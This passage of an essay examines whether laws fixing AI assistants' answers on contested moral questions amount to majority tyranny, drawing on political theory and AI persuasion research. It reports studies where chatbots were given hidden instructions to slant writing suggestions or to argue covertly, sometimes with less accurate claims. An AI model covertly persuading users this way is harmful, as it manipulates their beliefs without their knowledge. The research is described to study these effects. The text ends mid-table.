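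The same people can lose most of the time even if opinion doesn't divide perfectly into blocs. Suppose the 100 citizens form a bloc of 60 and a bloc of 40. Members of the larger bloc reject the winning answer 10% of the time, while members of the smaller bloc reject it 85% of the time. The votes still split 60 to 40 on average. If each citizen's departures from her bloc are independent, about eight of the 40 would lose all ten votes, and nearly all of them would lose at least six. A member of the smaller bloc often disagrees with her own side, but she is still in a persistent minority for most purposes.

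Bundling makes the pattern more rigid. If one statute sets all ten answers, legislators vote only once, and a party with 60% of the seats can pass the whole list even if some of the rules would fail on their own. The other legislators can't trade their votes on one rule for help with another. Bundling can also help minorities, as it did when the Catholics and hunters succeeded by treating two rules as a package. But they had to negotiate their package, while a party with a secure majority can write one by itself.

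An election bundles issues together, because each voter has to choose one candidate's views on everything. Nenad Stojanović, in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution* (2026), therefore proposes frequent referendums decided by simple majority. He argues that people have many identities besides the one that puts them in a minority, so no group would lose every time. That may be true of many societies, but referendums can't guarantee it, since the black voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example lose every referendum.

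Legislatures can weaken the pattern too. Waldron describes a 1966 debate on abortion in the British House of Commons, in which the parties let their members vote freely. Labour and Conservative members spoke on both sides, and opponents of the bill praised how respectfully others had listened to them. A legislature could also hold a free vote on each question about how AI should answer. That would reveal any disagreements within the parties, though it couldn't create them.

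The size of the electorate also matters. Madison thought a single group was more likely to dominate a state than the whole country. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* connects this to unstable coalitions, since a majority in one state is often a minority nationally and needs allies that other groups can lure away. Most American chatbot bills have come from the states, where Madison would expect fixed majorities to be more common.

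### Taking turns

The legal scholar Lani Guinier thought majority rule was unfair when it did not promise reciprocity. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, she notes that an outvoted minority has to rely on "the golden rule", hoping the majority will treat it as the majority would want to be treated. This fails when the majority is permanent, because it never expects to need the same treatment in return. Guinier wanted groups to take turns instead.

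Her main proposal, in *Tests of Political Fairness*, was cumulative voting. If a city council has five seats, each voter gets five votes and may give them all to one candidate. Suppose the 100 citizens are again divided into blocs of 60 and 40. In an ordinary citywide election, voters can give each candidate only one vote, so the larger bloc's five candidates get 60 votes each and win every seat. With cumulative voting, the smaller bloc has 200 votes and can give 100 to each of two candidates. The larger bloc has 300 votes, which is only 75 each if it spreads them over four candidates, so it can't stop the smaller bloc from winning two seats.

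Guinier developed this idea for places where voting divides along racial lines, and she preferred it to drawing districts with black or Latino majorities. The government doesn't have to sort anyone by race, because voters form their own groups at each election. According to *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*, her proposals mainly protect ideological minorities and keep majority rule. They therefore suit disputes over AI answers, in which the outvoted may share only a belief.

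A bloc with two of five seats still loses every vote if the other three members vote together. Cumulative voting would help the smaller bloc win on an AI rule only when the larger bloc splits. Guinier hoped for such splits and expected the system to reward alliances between groups. But in an electorate thoroughly sorted into two blocs, the minority would have a voice in the debate and still lose the votes on all ten rules.

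Taking turns on the answers themselves would be stranger, since few people would want an assistant that condemns abortion one year and defends it the next. The groups could instead divide up the questions, with the smaller bloc setting four of the ten answers. But someone who thinks abortion is killing would hardly feel compensated by getting to set the answer on immigration. Taking turns works best for things people can trade, such as road budgets. On questions of conscience, each side may reasonably prefer that nobody set the answer.

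### A test for telling tyranny from defeat

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a proposed rule for AI answers.

1. Whom does the rule harm, and which right or basic interest of theirs does it harm? Disliking the answer is not enough.
2. Is the harm wrongful? It helps to ask whether the majority would accept a rule of the same kind that enforced its opponents' view.
3. Were the people it harms on the losing side?
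4. Do they lose nearly every vote of this sort, with no realistic prospect of finding allies?

A majority commits tyranny when it passes a rule that wrongfully harms the rights or basic interests of the people it outvoted, even if they never lose another vote. Repeated defeat alone doesn't prove tyranny, because forty people might lose ten votes on rules that treat them fairly. But if Christiano is right, repeated defeat weakens the majority's claim to the minority's obedience and gives the minority a claim to consultation or an exemption. It is also a reason to examine the alleged harm more closely, since the majority has not needed to listen to the people who say they are suffering it.

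The second question is the hardest to answer impartially. A majority that would be outraged if its opponents imposed their answers on it has good reason to think that its own rule harms an interest worth protecting. It may object that its own rule is true and its opponents' is false, but on a contested question, informed people on the other side can say the same.

A requirement to remind users that they are talking to a machine doesn't count as tyranny under the first question, since nobody can name a basic interest that it harms. The rule about blood transfusions is much more worrying. Jehovah's Witnesses can point to an interest in not having the state disparage their faith through a tool they use every day. They lost the vote, they have few natural allies on the issue, and most Christians would hardly accept an assistant that had to call their own sacraments irrational.

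The abortion statement is harder to classify. The outvoted user's best argument is that she has a right to make up her mind without the state choosing what her assistant tells her. If she has that right, so does everyone else who uses an assistant, and the statute also wrongs the people who voted for it.

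## Why might a legal default in AI threaten thought as well as conduct?

Most laws leave people free to disagree with them. A driver who keeps to a speed limit can still believe it is too low. But a law on how AI systems answer contested questions might affect what people believe before they have a view to defend. Tocqueville and Mill both thought majorities could influence belief in this way even without a law.

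Tocqueville wrote that a European king's power is physical, so it controls what his subjects do but not what they want. An American majority also has moral power, partly because people assume that many heads are wiser than one. In his account, Americans argued freely while the majority was undecided and fell silent once it had made up its mind. A writer who kept dissenting was not burned, but his political career ended, people who secretly agreed with him stayed away, and he eventually gave up. Under this sort of tyranny, Tocqueville wrote, "the body is left free, and the soul is enslaved". He added that the Inquisition never stopped anti-religious books from circulating in Spain, while the American majority removed even the wish to publish them.

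Tocqueville plainly exaggerated when he wrote that America had no freedom of opinion, and most of his evidence concerns what people said in public. Some Americans told him in private about the defects of their laws, because he was a foreigner who would soon leave, but said something else to their neighbours. These people had therefore kept their own opinions. Today people can tell an AI assistant things they would not say in public, as those Americans did with Tocqueville. A law governing the assistant's answers would affect a kind of private conversation that the majority he described left alone.

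Mill thought social tyranny could be worse than many kinds of political oppression. Its penalties are milder, but it leaves fewer means of escape and reaches much further into the details of life. It can also prevent individuality from forming, because the rules people grow up with seem self-evident to them. Mill was writing mainly about opinion not backed by law. He thought people in the England of 1859 still saw the government as separate from themselves and resented its interference. He expected that once the majority came to regard the government's opinions as its own, the government would threaten individual liberty as much as public opinion already did. A statute that required every AI assistant to adopt the majority's view of abortion would closely fit that prediction.

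A law that backs majority opinion makes some things worse for dissenters. Opinion varies from place to place, so someone who is miserable in a devout town may find friends in the city, but a statute imposes the same answer in both. Opinion also changes over time, while a statute stays in force until it is repealed, so assistants could go on repeating the view of a majority that no longer exists. But a statute has a text and sponsors, so opponents can read it, campaign against it and sue, none of which works against the disapproval of neighbours. These remedies depend on people knowing that the law is influencing the answers they get.

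### How a default could enter someone's reasoning

A woman whose father is dying might ask an assistant to summarise his doctor's letter, list his options, help her weigh them and draft an email to her brother. Suppose the law requires assistants to treat assisted dying as ordinary medical care or as suicide, depending on which side won in the legislature. Even if the assistant doesn't argue for anything, the law might affect whether assisted dying appears on the list, whether it comes first or last, and whether the email says "help to die" or "killing himself". She would then have worked through the problem in the legislature's vocabulary before asking herself what she thinks.

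A legal default's influence on thought matters most if people consult the assistant before forming their own view. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on chatbots, one dependent participant described asking AI for help "before actually thinking about the solution". This shows that the habit exists, but not that it is common. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource the forming of opinions may reason less well for themselves, and that a single recommendation can become an anchor from which people adjust too little. People with settled convictions are less vulnerable. A legal default may therefore have little effect on the thinking of today's dissenters but more on that of their children, whose views are not yet settled.

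The influence is also hard to notice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that chatbots sway people without their knowing it because users assume the tool is neutral. A newspaper reader usually knows the paper's politics, but the woman with the dying father sees one summary and cannot tell from the screen how a different one would have read.

Some laws would influence users more noticeably than others. A scripted statement such as South Dakota's is conspicuous, and regular users would soon learn to skip it. A broad duty like Idaho's "truth-seeking" could influence every summary without adding a recognisable sentence, so the cruder, scripted law may be less of a threat to thought. A majority-set default can therefore matter even though users are free to change it, because they first have to notice it.

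Chatbots also tend to flatter users, but this gives dissenters only limited protection. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did. Flattery reinforces only views that users already hold and reveal, however, and a law that fixed the answer would override the flattery. Experiments are needed to show how far any of this changes people's minds.

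So far, the argument applies equally to companies, since a company that slants its summaries has the same kind of influence as a legislature. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes a similar complaint about companies, predicting that democratic pluralism will erode if a handful of culturally uniform systems mediate public reasoning. To show that a legislature is more dangerous, the objector needs to identify something a law can do that a single company cannot, and the obvious candidate is binding every company at once.

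### When every assistant makes the same mistake

Farmers who plant a single crop risk losing everything to one disease. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the similar case where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones.

When AI systems share a default, they can all fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three assistants each misrepresent a minority's beliefs in 10% of conversations. If their errors are independent, a user who asks all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of hearing the misrepresentation every time. If a single law causes all the errors, her chance is 1 in 10, and the measure is 100. A second assistant that might otherwise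 have corrected the first would then seem to confirm its error.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested decision systems (not chatbots), they found that sharing training data reliably made the systems fail more of the same people. Building on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. So systems built from shared parts don't always fail the same people. A vague statute might likewise leave assistants fairly different, because each company would interpret it differently. Companies couldn't do that if the statute dictated the answer, and fear of being sued could make their assistants more alike even under a vague one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that narrow legal standards of accuracy give developers a reason to follow dominant norms.

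Monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that hire from the same pool in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had relied on their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second must take the next name on the same flawed list, whereas its own ranking would have been an independent assessment.

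This result doesn't apply neatly to beliefs, because the firms compete for candidates, while two citizens can hold the same opinion without interfering with each other. Still, it suggests that a tool can help each user individually and yet harm the group by replacing independent judgements.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture in general. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so a shared hiring algorithm changes who is left without work but not how many. They accept that some fields have no such limit. For example, every film jury could give its prize to the same actor. Opinions have no such limit either, since everybody can adopt the same one.

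Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it discourages exploration. In their model, people choose in turn between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance and everybody sees the same record, everybody may abandon it for good. If people belong to separate groups with separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to misjudge the options when everyone shares one record. Mill similarly praised the "varied experiments" of individuals and wanted the state to spread what they learned instead of allowing only its own experiments. The parallel is looser for moral questions, because people disagree about what would count as a good result.

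Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage from a shared hiring algorithm, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. Similarly, an AI company could attract people who disagree with the prevailing answer by offering a different one. A law that fixed the answer would forbid this, which is the best reason to fear a legislature more than a dominant company.

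Competition between AI companies may not produce much variety anyway. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, reports that models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the evidence is weaker than it looked. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But the answers also included dozens of rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. If moral answers follow the same pattern, a law would add less uniformity than the objection assumes, but it could still prevent users from getting a different answer by asking for one.

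### Moderate answers that nobody holds

Requiring moderation by law may not avoid these problems. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which training produces a calm assistant that acknowledges all perspectives and recommends compromise. A single moderate answer can hide that people fall into clusters with incompatible values.

For instance, 100 people might rate assisted dying from 0 (always wrong) to 10 (always acceptable), with 50 choosing 1 and 50 choosing 9. The average is 5, which nobody chose. An assistant that took this middle position would look fair to many legislators, but it would mislead the woman with the dying father about what her fellow citizens think. It would also keep people on each side from seeing how many others agree with them. Tocqueville's dissenting author gave up partly because the people who shared his view kept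 quiet.

### Schools, broadcasters and doctors

States shaped beliefs long before AI. Mill objected to this too, calling general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He thought the mould would suit whoever held power, including a majority, and he would accept state schools only as one competitor among many. Democracies mostly ignored him, and few people who went to a state school would call it a despotism over the mind. A supporter of legislated AI values can reasonably ask why a legislature should be allowed to set the history syllabus but not an assistant's answers.

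Many of the differences between an AI assistant and a school or public broadcaster are matters of degree, and some make schools look worse. Children have to attend school for years, at an age when they have few settled opinions. An assistant reaches adults too and covers more subjects, but nobody has to use it. A teacher who dislikes the syllabus can show it, and classmates argue back, while an assistant that follows the law gives the required answer every time. A public broadcaster gives millions of people the same programme, so critics can record it and complain. An assistant's answers are private and vary with the question, which makes a slant harder to document.

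South Dakota already speaks through a private adviser whom the listener trusts when it requires doctors to make a statement to women seeking abortions. This makes doctors a closer precedent than schools, and AI would extend the practice from one consultation to almost any subject.

If an AI assistant differs in kind from a teacher, a broadcaster or a doctor, it is probably because it drafts people's personal messages, which they don't normally do. When an assistant writes a woman's email to her brother and a law influences the wording, her brother receives the majority's framing as her own opinion, and she may find herself defending it. A pupil who has to write an essay is in a similar position, but she at least knows who set the question.

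### Laws that require several answers

A law could also widen the range of views that people encounter. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a government that orders AI companies to reflect diverse viewpoints in political information. Brown also discusses the argument that citizens' right to information might justify making private media fairly present different views on controversial issues. The same reasoning, Brown notes, could require chatbots to give contrasting answers.

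Mill's plan for public examinations suggests how such a law might work. On religion and politics, he wanted examiners to test students on which opinions people hold and on what grounds, never on which opinions are true. An atheist could then take an examination in the evidences of Christianity without professing belief in them. Under a similar rule, an assistant might explain how a Catholic priest, a hospice doctor and a campaigner for assisted dying would each think about the father's situation. That would avoid the false consensus that worries Neuman. It also partly resembles the "ensemble" that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, a single algorithm that pools many others. They think it could in principle match or beat the separate algorithms but may not be feasible to build.

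If the law required AI assistants to present several views, somebody would still have to decide which questions are contested and which positions deserve a place. If the legislature decides, the majority can leave out a small sect or describe it badly. Neuman asks whether a hateful position should get equal influence, and concludes that no way of weighting the voices is neutral. The duty would also force an assistant that a religious community had built for its own members to present views that the community rejects. Tang would prefer that communities have assistants tuned to their own histories and norms. A legislature could exempt any assistant with an openly declared outlook, and apply the duty only to those that people use as general advisers.

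## How much do AI systems change what their users think?

AI systems can change people's opinions, sometimes by more than ten points on a 100-point scale after one conversation. But the largest effects come from experiments in which a chatbot is set up to argue, and they mostly fade within months. When a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use, average opinion moved by about 1 point. A default set by the majority could resemble either case, depending partly on how often people ask AI about contested questions.

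### How many people ask AI for advice

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and a third had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Daily use was less common, at 20% across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of young people in the first three countries had used AI no more than a few times in the past month.

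In an Ipsos BVA poll of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026, nearly half said they had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026). Most also found it easy to discuss such matters with friends (68%) and with parents (61%).

Adults seem to confide in AI less. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 20% of those under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social encounters with AI.

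"Advice" in these surveys could mean help with a text message or help deciding whether to have an abortion, so the surveys show only that people, especially the young, have given AI an opportunity to influence them.

### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

This line of research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. One version of the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good, and the other had one to argue that it is bad. In early trials the model stopped arguing its assigned side when a writer argued strongly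 for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A company could use similar hidden instructions to comply with a state law on AI answers.

Patricia Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used a slanted assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards. But Jakesch and colleagues, who ran the study, deliberately used a strong slant to find out what was possible, and they avoided topics on which people have entrenched views, as many do on abortion.

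Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments on harder subjects, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group used an AI assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words favouring the tests. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing unaided. On a five-point scale, users of the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, and reading the list had less effect.

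The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks beforehand to measure any change. Users of the slanted assistant shifted towards its side, and the control group did not. This result matters more for the objection than the social media one, because the death penalty is clearly a contested question.

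Half a point is a large shift, about an eighth of the scale's full range. Yet roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This is good evidence that people can fail to notice a slant, at least over one short essay. The researchers did not test whether the change lasted for weeks or whether repeated use would increase it.

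They also don't know why it happened. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers who use AI suggestions move from retrieving ideas from memory to judging and elaborating the ideas on the screen. None of these explanations requires the assistant to persuade anyone by argument, so a legal default that influenced only drafting could still affect what people believe.

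### Chatbots that argue openly

Experiments on open persuasion have involved far more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the most persuasive arguments contained the most facts and evidence, and accuracy tended to fall as arguments became denser.

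*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The median discussion in the first study's format lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

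Compared with that control group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for charity.

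The researchers traced most of this advantage to volume. AI wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54. When they limited AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

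Most of the change did not last. When 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift is still surprising so long after a single short chat. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did not test whether repeated conversations would prevent the fading. An assistant that follows a state law would have many chances to repeat itself.

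Advertising is a useful comparison because political parties already try to persuade voters at scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The same legal wording might therefore affect users of one assistant more than users of another.

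A legislature would not need to tailor its messages to persuade people either. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that messages fitted to the individual, and conversations that asked people to think the issue through, persuaded little better than one generic message. A fixed statement like South Dakota's could have some effect on people who read it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

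All these participants had agreed to discuss an assigned subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

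Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread of opinion), while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

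This is the best available evidence against the objection's third premise, and it is fairly strong. Neither a law nor a company can make people ask about abortion. If a covert campaign with a single target barely moves opinion in eight weeks, a vaguer legal duty might move it less.

But an average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone's opinion moved slightly, or that the tenth of users who raised the policy moved by 10 points while everyone else's opinion didn't change. The average matters for public opinion as a whole, but the effect on people who ask is more relevant to whether the law wrongs a woman who asks about abortion. Religious and moral opinions may also change more or less easily than opinions on an economic policy.

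The experiment lasted eight weeks, but a law might last for decades. Nothing in the experiment implies that the effect would keep growing by 1 point every eight weeks, which would bring it to 6.5 points in a year, and the fading that Hackenburg and Wagner's team measured suggests it wouldn't. Still, even a lasting effect of 1 point would matter somewhat in a state divided 51 to 49, because a majority that wrote the law could use it to add to its own lead.

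Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over into the real world. David Rand, who worked on election experiments with chatbots, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that people must first choose to engage with the bot, "a high bar to clear". This difficulty would be smaller for a legal default than for a political party's chatbot, because popular assistants already have an audience, but users would still have to raise the subject.

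### When warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants about a writing assistant's bias did not reduce its effect on their views, whether they were told before writing or immediately afterwards. The researchers had expected such warnings to protect people.

Warnings about chatbots have worked better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among orthodox economists on an economic policy. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. It was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit from telling users that a chatbot intended to persuade them.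 *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson about AI also gave some protection.

The difference may come from what the user is doing. Someone who hears an argument can discount it or argue back, but someone who is drafting may work the assistant's idea into her own sentence before she remembers the warning. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different warnings and topics.

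If it is right, a notice that a state law had shaped an answer would help some dissenters. A notice such as "The legislature requires this answer" might work like the warning about the opposing party, at least for people who know which party controls the legislature. It would probably do less for the woman who asks an assistant to draft an email about her dying father. Supporters of the law might also trust the answer more because their own side chose it.

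### Whether people's opinions become more alike

An AI assistant can shift people's opinions without narrowing the differences between them. Suppose half a population opposes a policy, rating it 20 out of 100, and the other half supports it, rating it 80. If a slanted assistant raises everyone's rating by 10 points, the two groups are still 60 points apart. If it raises opponents' ratings by 13 points and supporters' by 3, the gap falls to 50. A shared default would therefore make people more alike only if it moved opponents further than supporters.

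*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI about housing, immigration and economic policy made people less confident in their beliefs but failed to make them more confident. The loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. The AI had instructions to weaken or strengthen people's views, so the result does not show how an AI with majority-set values would affect users if it were not told to persuade them. But if the same pattern held, such an AI would mainly affect the people who had lost the vote, making them doubt their views while leaving most of the majority as confident as before.

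Researchers have better evidence that AI changes users' writing style than that it changes their opinions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western, with less cultural nuance. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI-assisted writing changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. A man who receives an AI-assisted email from his sibling about their dying father could likewise get the wrong impression of what the sibling thinks.

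People who write with AI need not end up writing alike. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier work by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's argumentative essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were. This gives some support to laws that require AI systems to give several answers. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, worries that AI can homogenise thoughts as well as words. But those experiments compared average opinions, which can shift without individual opinions becoming more alike.

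### How often people keep a default

Defaults can have large effects outside AI. More workers generally save for a pension when their employer enrols them unless they opt out than when they have to sign up. Jakesch and colleagues extend this idea to language, suggesting that an AI assistant can influence opinion by making some views easier to express than others.

The share of workers who keep a default pension plan is a poor guide to how many people would keep a default set by law in AI systems. A worker chooses once and may find the form tedious, while a chatbot user can ask for another point of view in one sentence. But the worker knows she has a pension plan, while the user may not know that an answer is slanted and would have to remember to ask again on each new subject.

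The writing experiments give a rough indication of how much AI systems change users' views. About 30% of the people who used Williams-Ceci's writing assistant accepted none of its suggested words, but reading the suggestions shifted their views too.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a different kind of test, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. People may defer less on abortion than on a quick judgement about faces, since they have more reason to trust their own convictions.

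A default's average effect on public opinion is roughly the share of people who ask about the subject, multiplied by the share of those who keep the default, multiplied by the average shift among those who keep it. If 20% ask, 90% of them keep the default, and their opinions move by an average of 5 points, public opinion moves by 0.9 points. This ignores people like Williams-Ceci's 30%, who shift anyway. The share who keep the default is missing, because Jakesch's participants could request a new suggestion but could not turn off the slant. Whether better settings would protect dissenters is a separate question.

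### From designed advocacy to a legal default

In most of these studies, the AI was instructed to change a person's mind. A default set by law might only determine the assistant's wording, leave out an option, or make the assistant decline to discuss something. None of the experiments tested such a default.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team found that AI persuaded people largely by making many claims, which is a reason to expect such a default to be weaker. Moving assisted dying from first to last in a list adds no claims, and a scripted sentence about abortion adds only one or two.

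An assistant can, however, influence opinion without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with AI, including a "non-directive" version with no explicit instructions to persuade. Opinions still shifted relative to the control group, and the effect in the non-directive version was stronger among people who initially disagreed with the AI. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to a legal default, although it tested an assistant's conversation and not a rule about what it must leave out.

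Omission is especially hard to detect with an opinion survey. A woman who never learns that assisted dying is an option for her father may keep the same moral views but make a different decision. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with about 4,000 Americans. A conversation of up to five minutes with an AI about inflation changed how people's expectations affected their spending, but had little effect on their uncertainty or their understanding of economics. The researchers would have missed the effect if they had asked only whether people had changed their minds.

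Refusals have a similar limit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a preliminary test in which one OpenAI model was asked ten times to argue for a flat tax. The model declined five times, and in one of those replies it compared tax approaches instead. A user might find that comparison helpful or evasive, but she would not get the argument she had asked for. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A legislature could gain the same power over every company's models at once.

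The evidence therefore supports the third premise only in a weaker form. AI can influence private reasoning, sometimes without the user noticing, but a law that only changed how AI systems word their answers would probably not transform public opinion in a few months. It could have a larger effect on individual decisions and on people who repeatedly consult an assistant about the same subject.

### An experiment that would test a legal default

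A good test would give people the same assistant for about a year and change only how it handled a few contested questions. Researchers would record everyone's opinions beforehand and then assign people at random to one of five versions:

- an ordinary assistant, as the control
- one that used the majority's vocabulary without arguing for its view
- one that left out an option the majority disapproved of
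- one that added a required statement to relevant answers
- one that had to present several opposing views

Half of each group would learn that the answers followed a rule written to resemble a state law. Within each half, only some people could change the default. This would show how many of them keep the default, and whether knowing about the rule makes them less likely to keep it.

The researchers should record how often each subject came up, and report the effect on all participants and on those who asked about it. They would need to compare participants by whether they raised the subject before seeing any altered answer, because those answers could discourage further questions. Besides opinions, they should measure confidence, decisions, whether people knew that an omitted option existed, and whether they could explain the other side's reasons. A follow-up six months after the experiment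 would show which effects lasted.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.034 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 13,600 people in each of the two groups they compare. Recording opinions beforehand reduces that number, because researchers can then adjust for differences that existed from the start. If *r* is the correlation between people's opinions before and after, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, *r* was 0.94, which would reduce the number to about 1,600 per group. Opinions drift more over a year, which lowers *r*. If *r* were 0.8, each group would need about 4,900 people, and the total would be higher still if the majority greatly outnumbered the dissenters.

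Such an experiment would also raise an ethical problem. Researchers normally tell participants about a deception afterwards, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling them did not undo the shift. Leaving out a medical option could harm someone facing a real decision, so researchers would have to test omissions with invented cases or on less serious subjects.

If a state passed such a law, researchers could study its effect without deceiving anyone themselves. They could survey people on both sides of the state's border before and after the law took effect, and compare how much opinions changed. The comparison would be less reliable than a randomised experiment, because opinion in a state that passes the law may already be moving toward the required answer. It would also fail if companies found it cheaper to give that answer to everyone in the country.

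## What would majority-set answers mean for religious and moral minorities?

Experiments on average opinion reveal little about how a law on AI answers would harm a particular believer, which depends mostly on what the law requires assistants to do. A legislature could choose from at least five rules for answering "Is it wrong to end a pregnancy?", and each would disadvantage different people.

Suppose three women ask that question in a state where most voters think early abortion is acceptable. One is a conservative Catholic, another is a secular progressive, and the third is an Orthodox Jew, whose tradition forbids most abortions but requires one if the pregnancy endangers the woman's life.

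| Rule for the assistant | Conservative Catholic | Secular progressive | Orthodox Jew |
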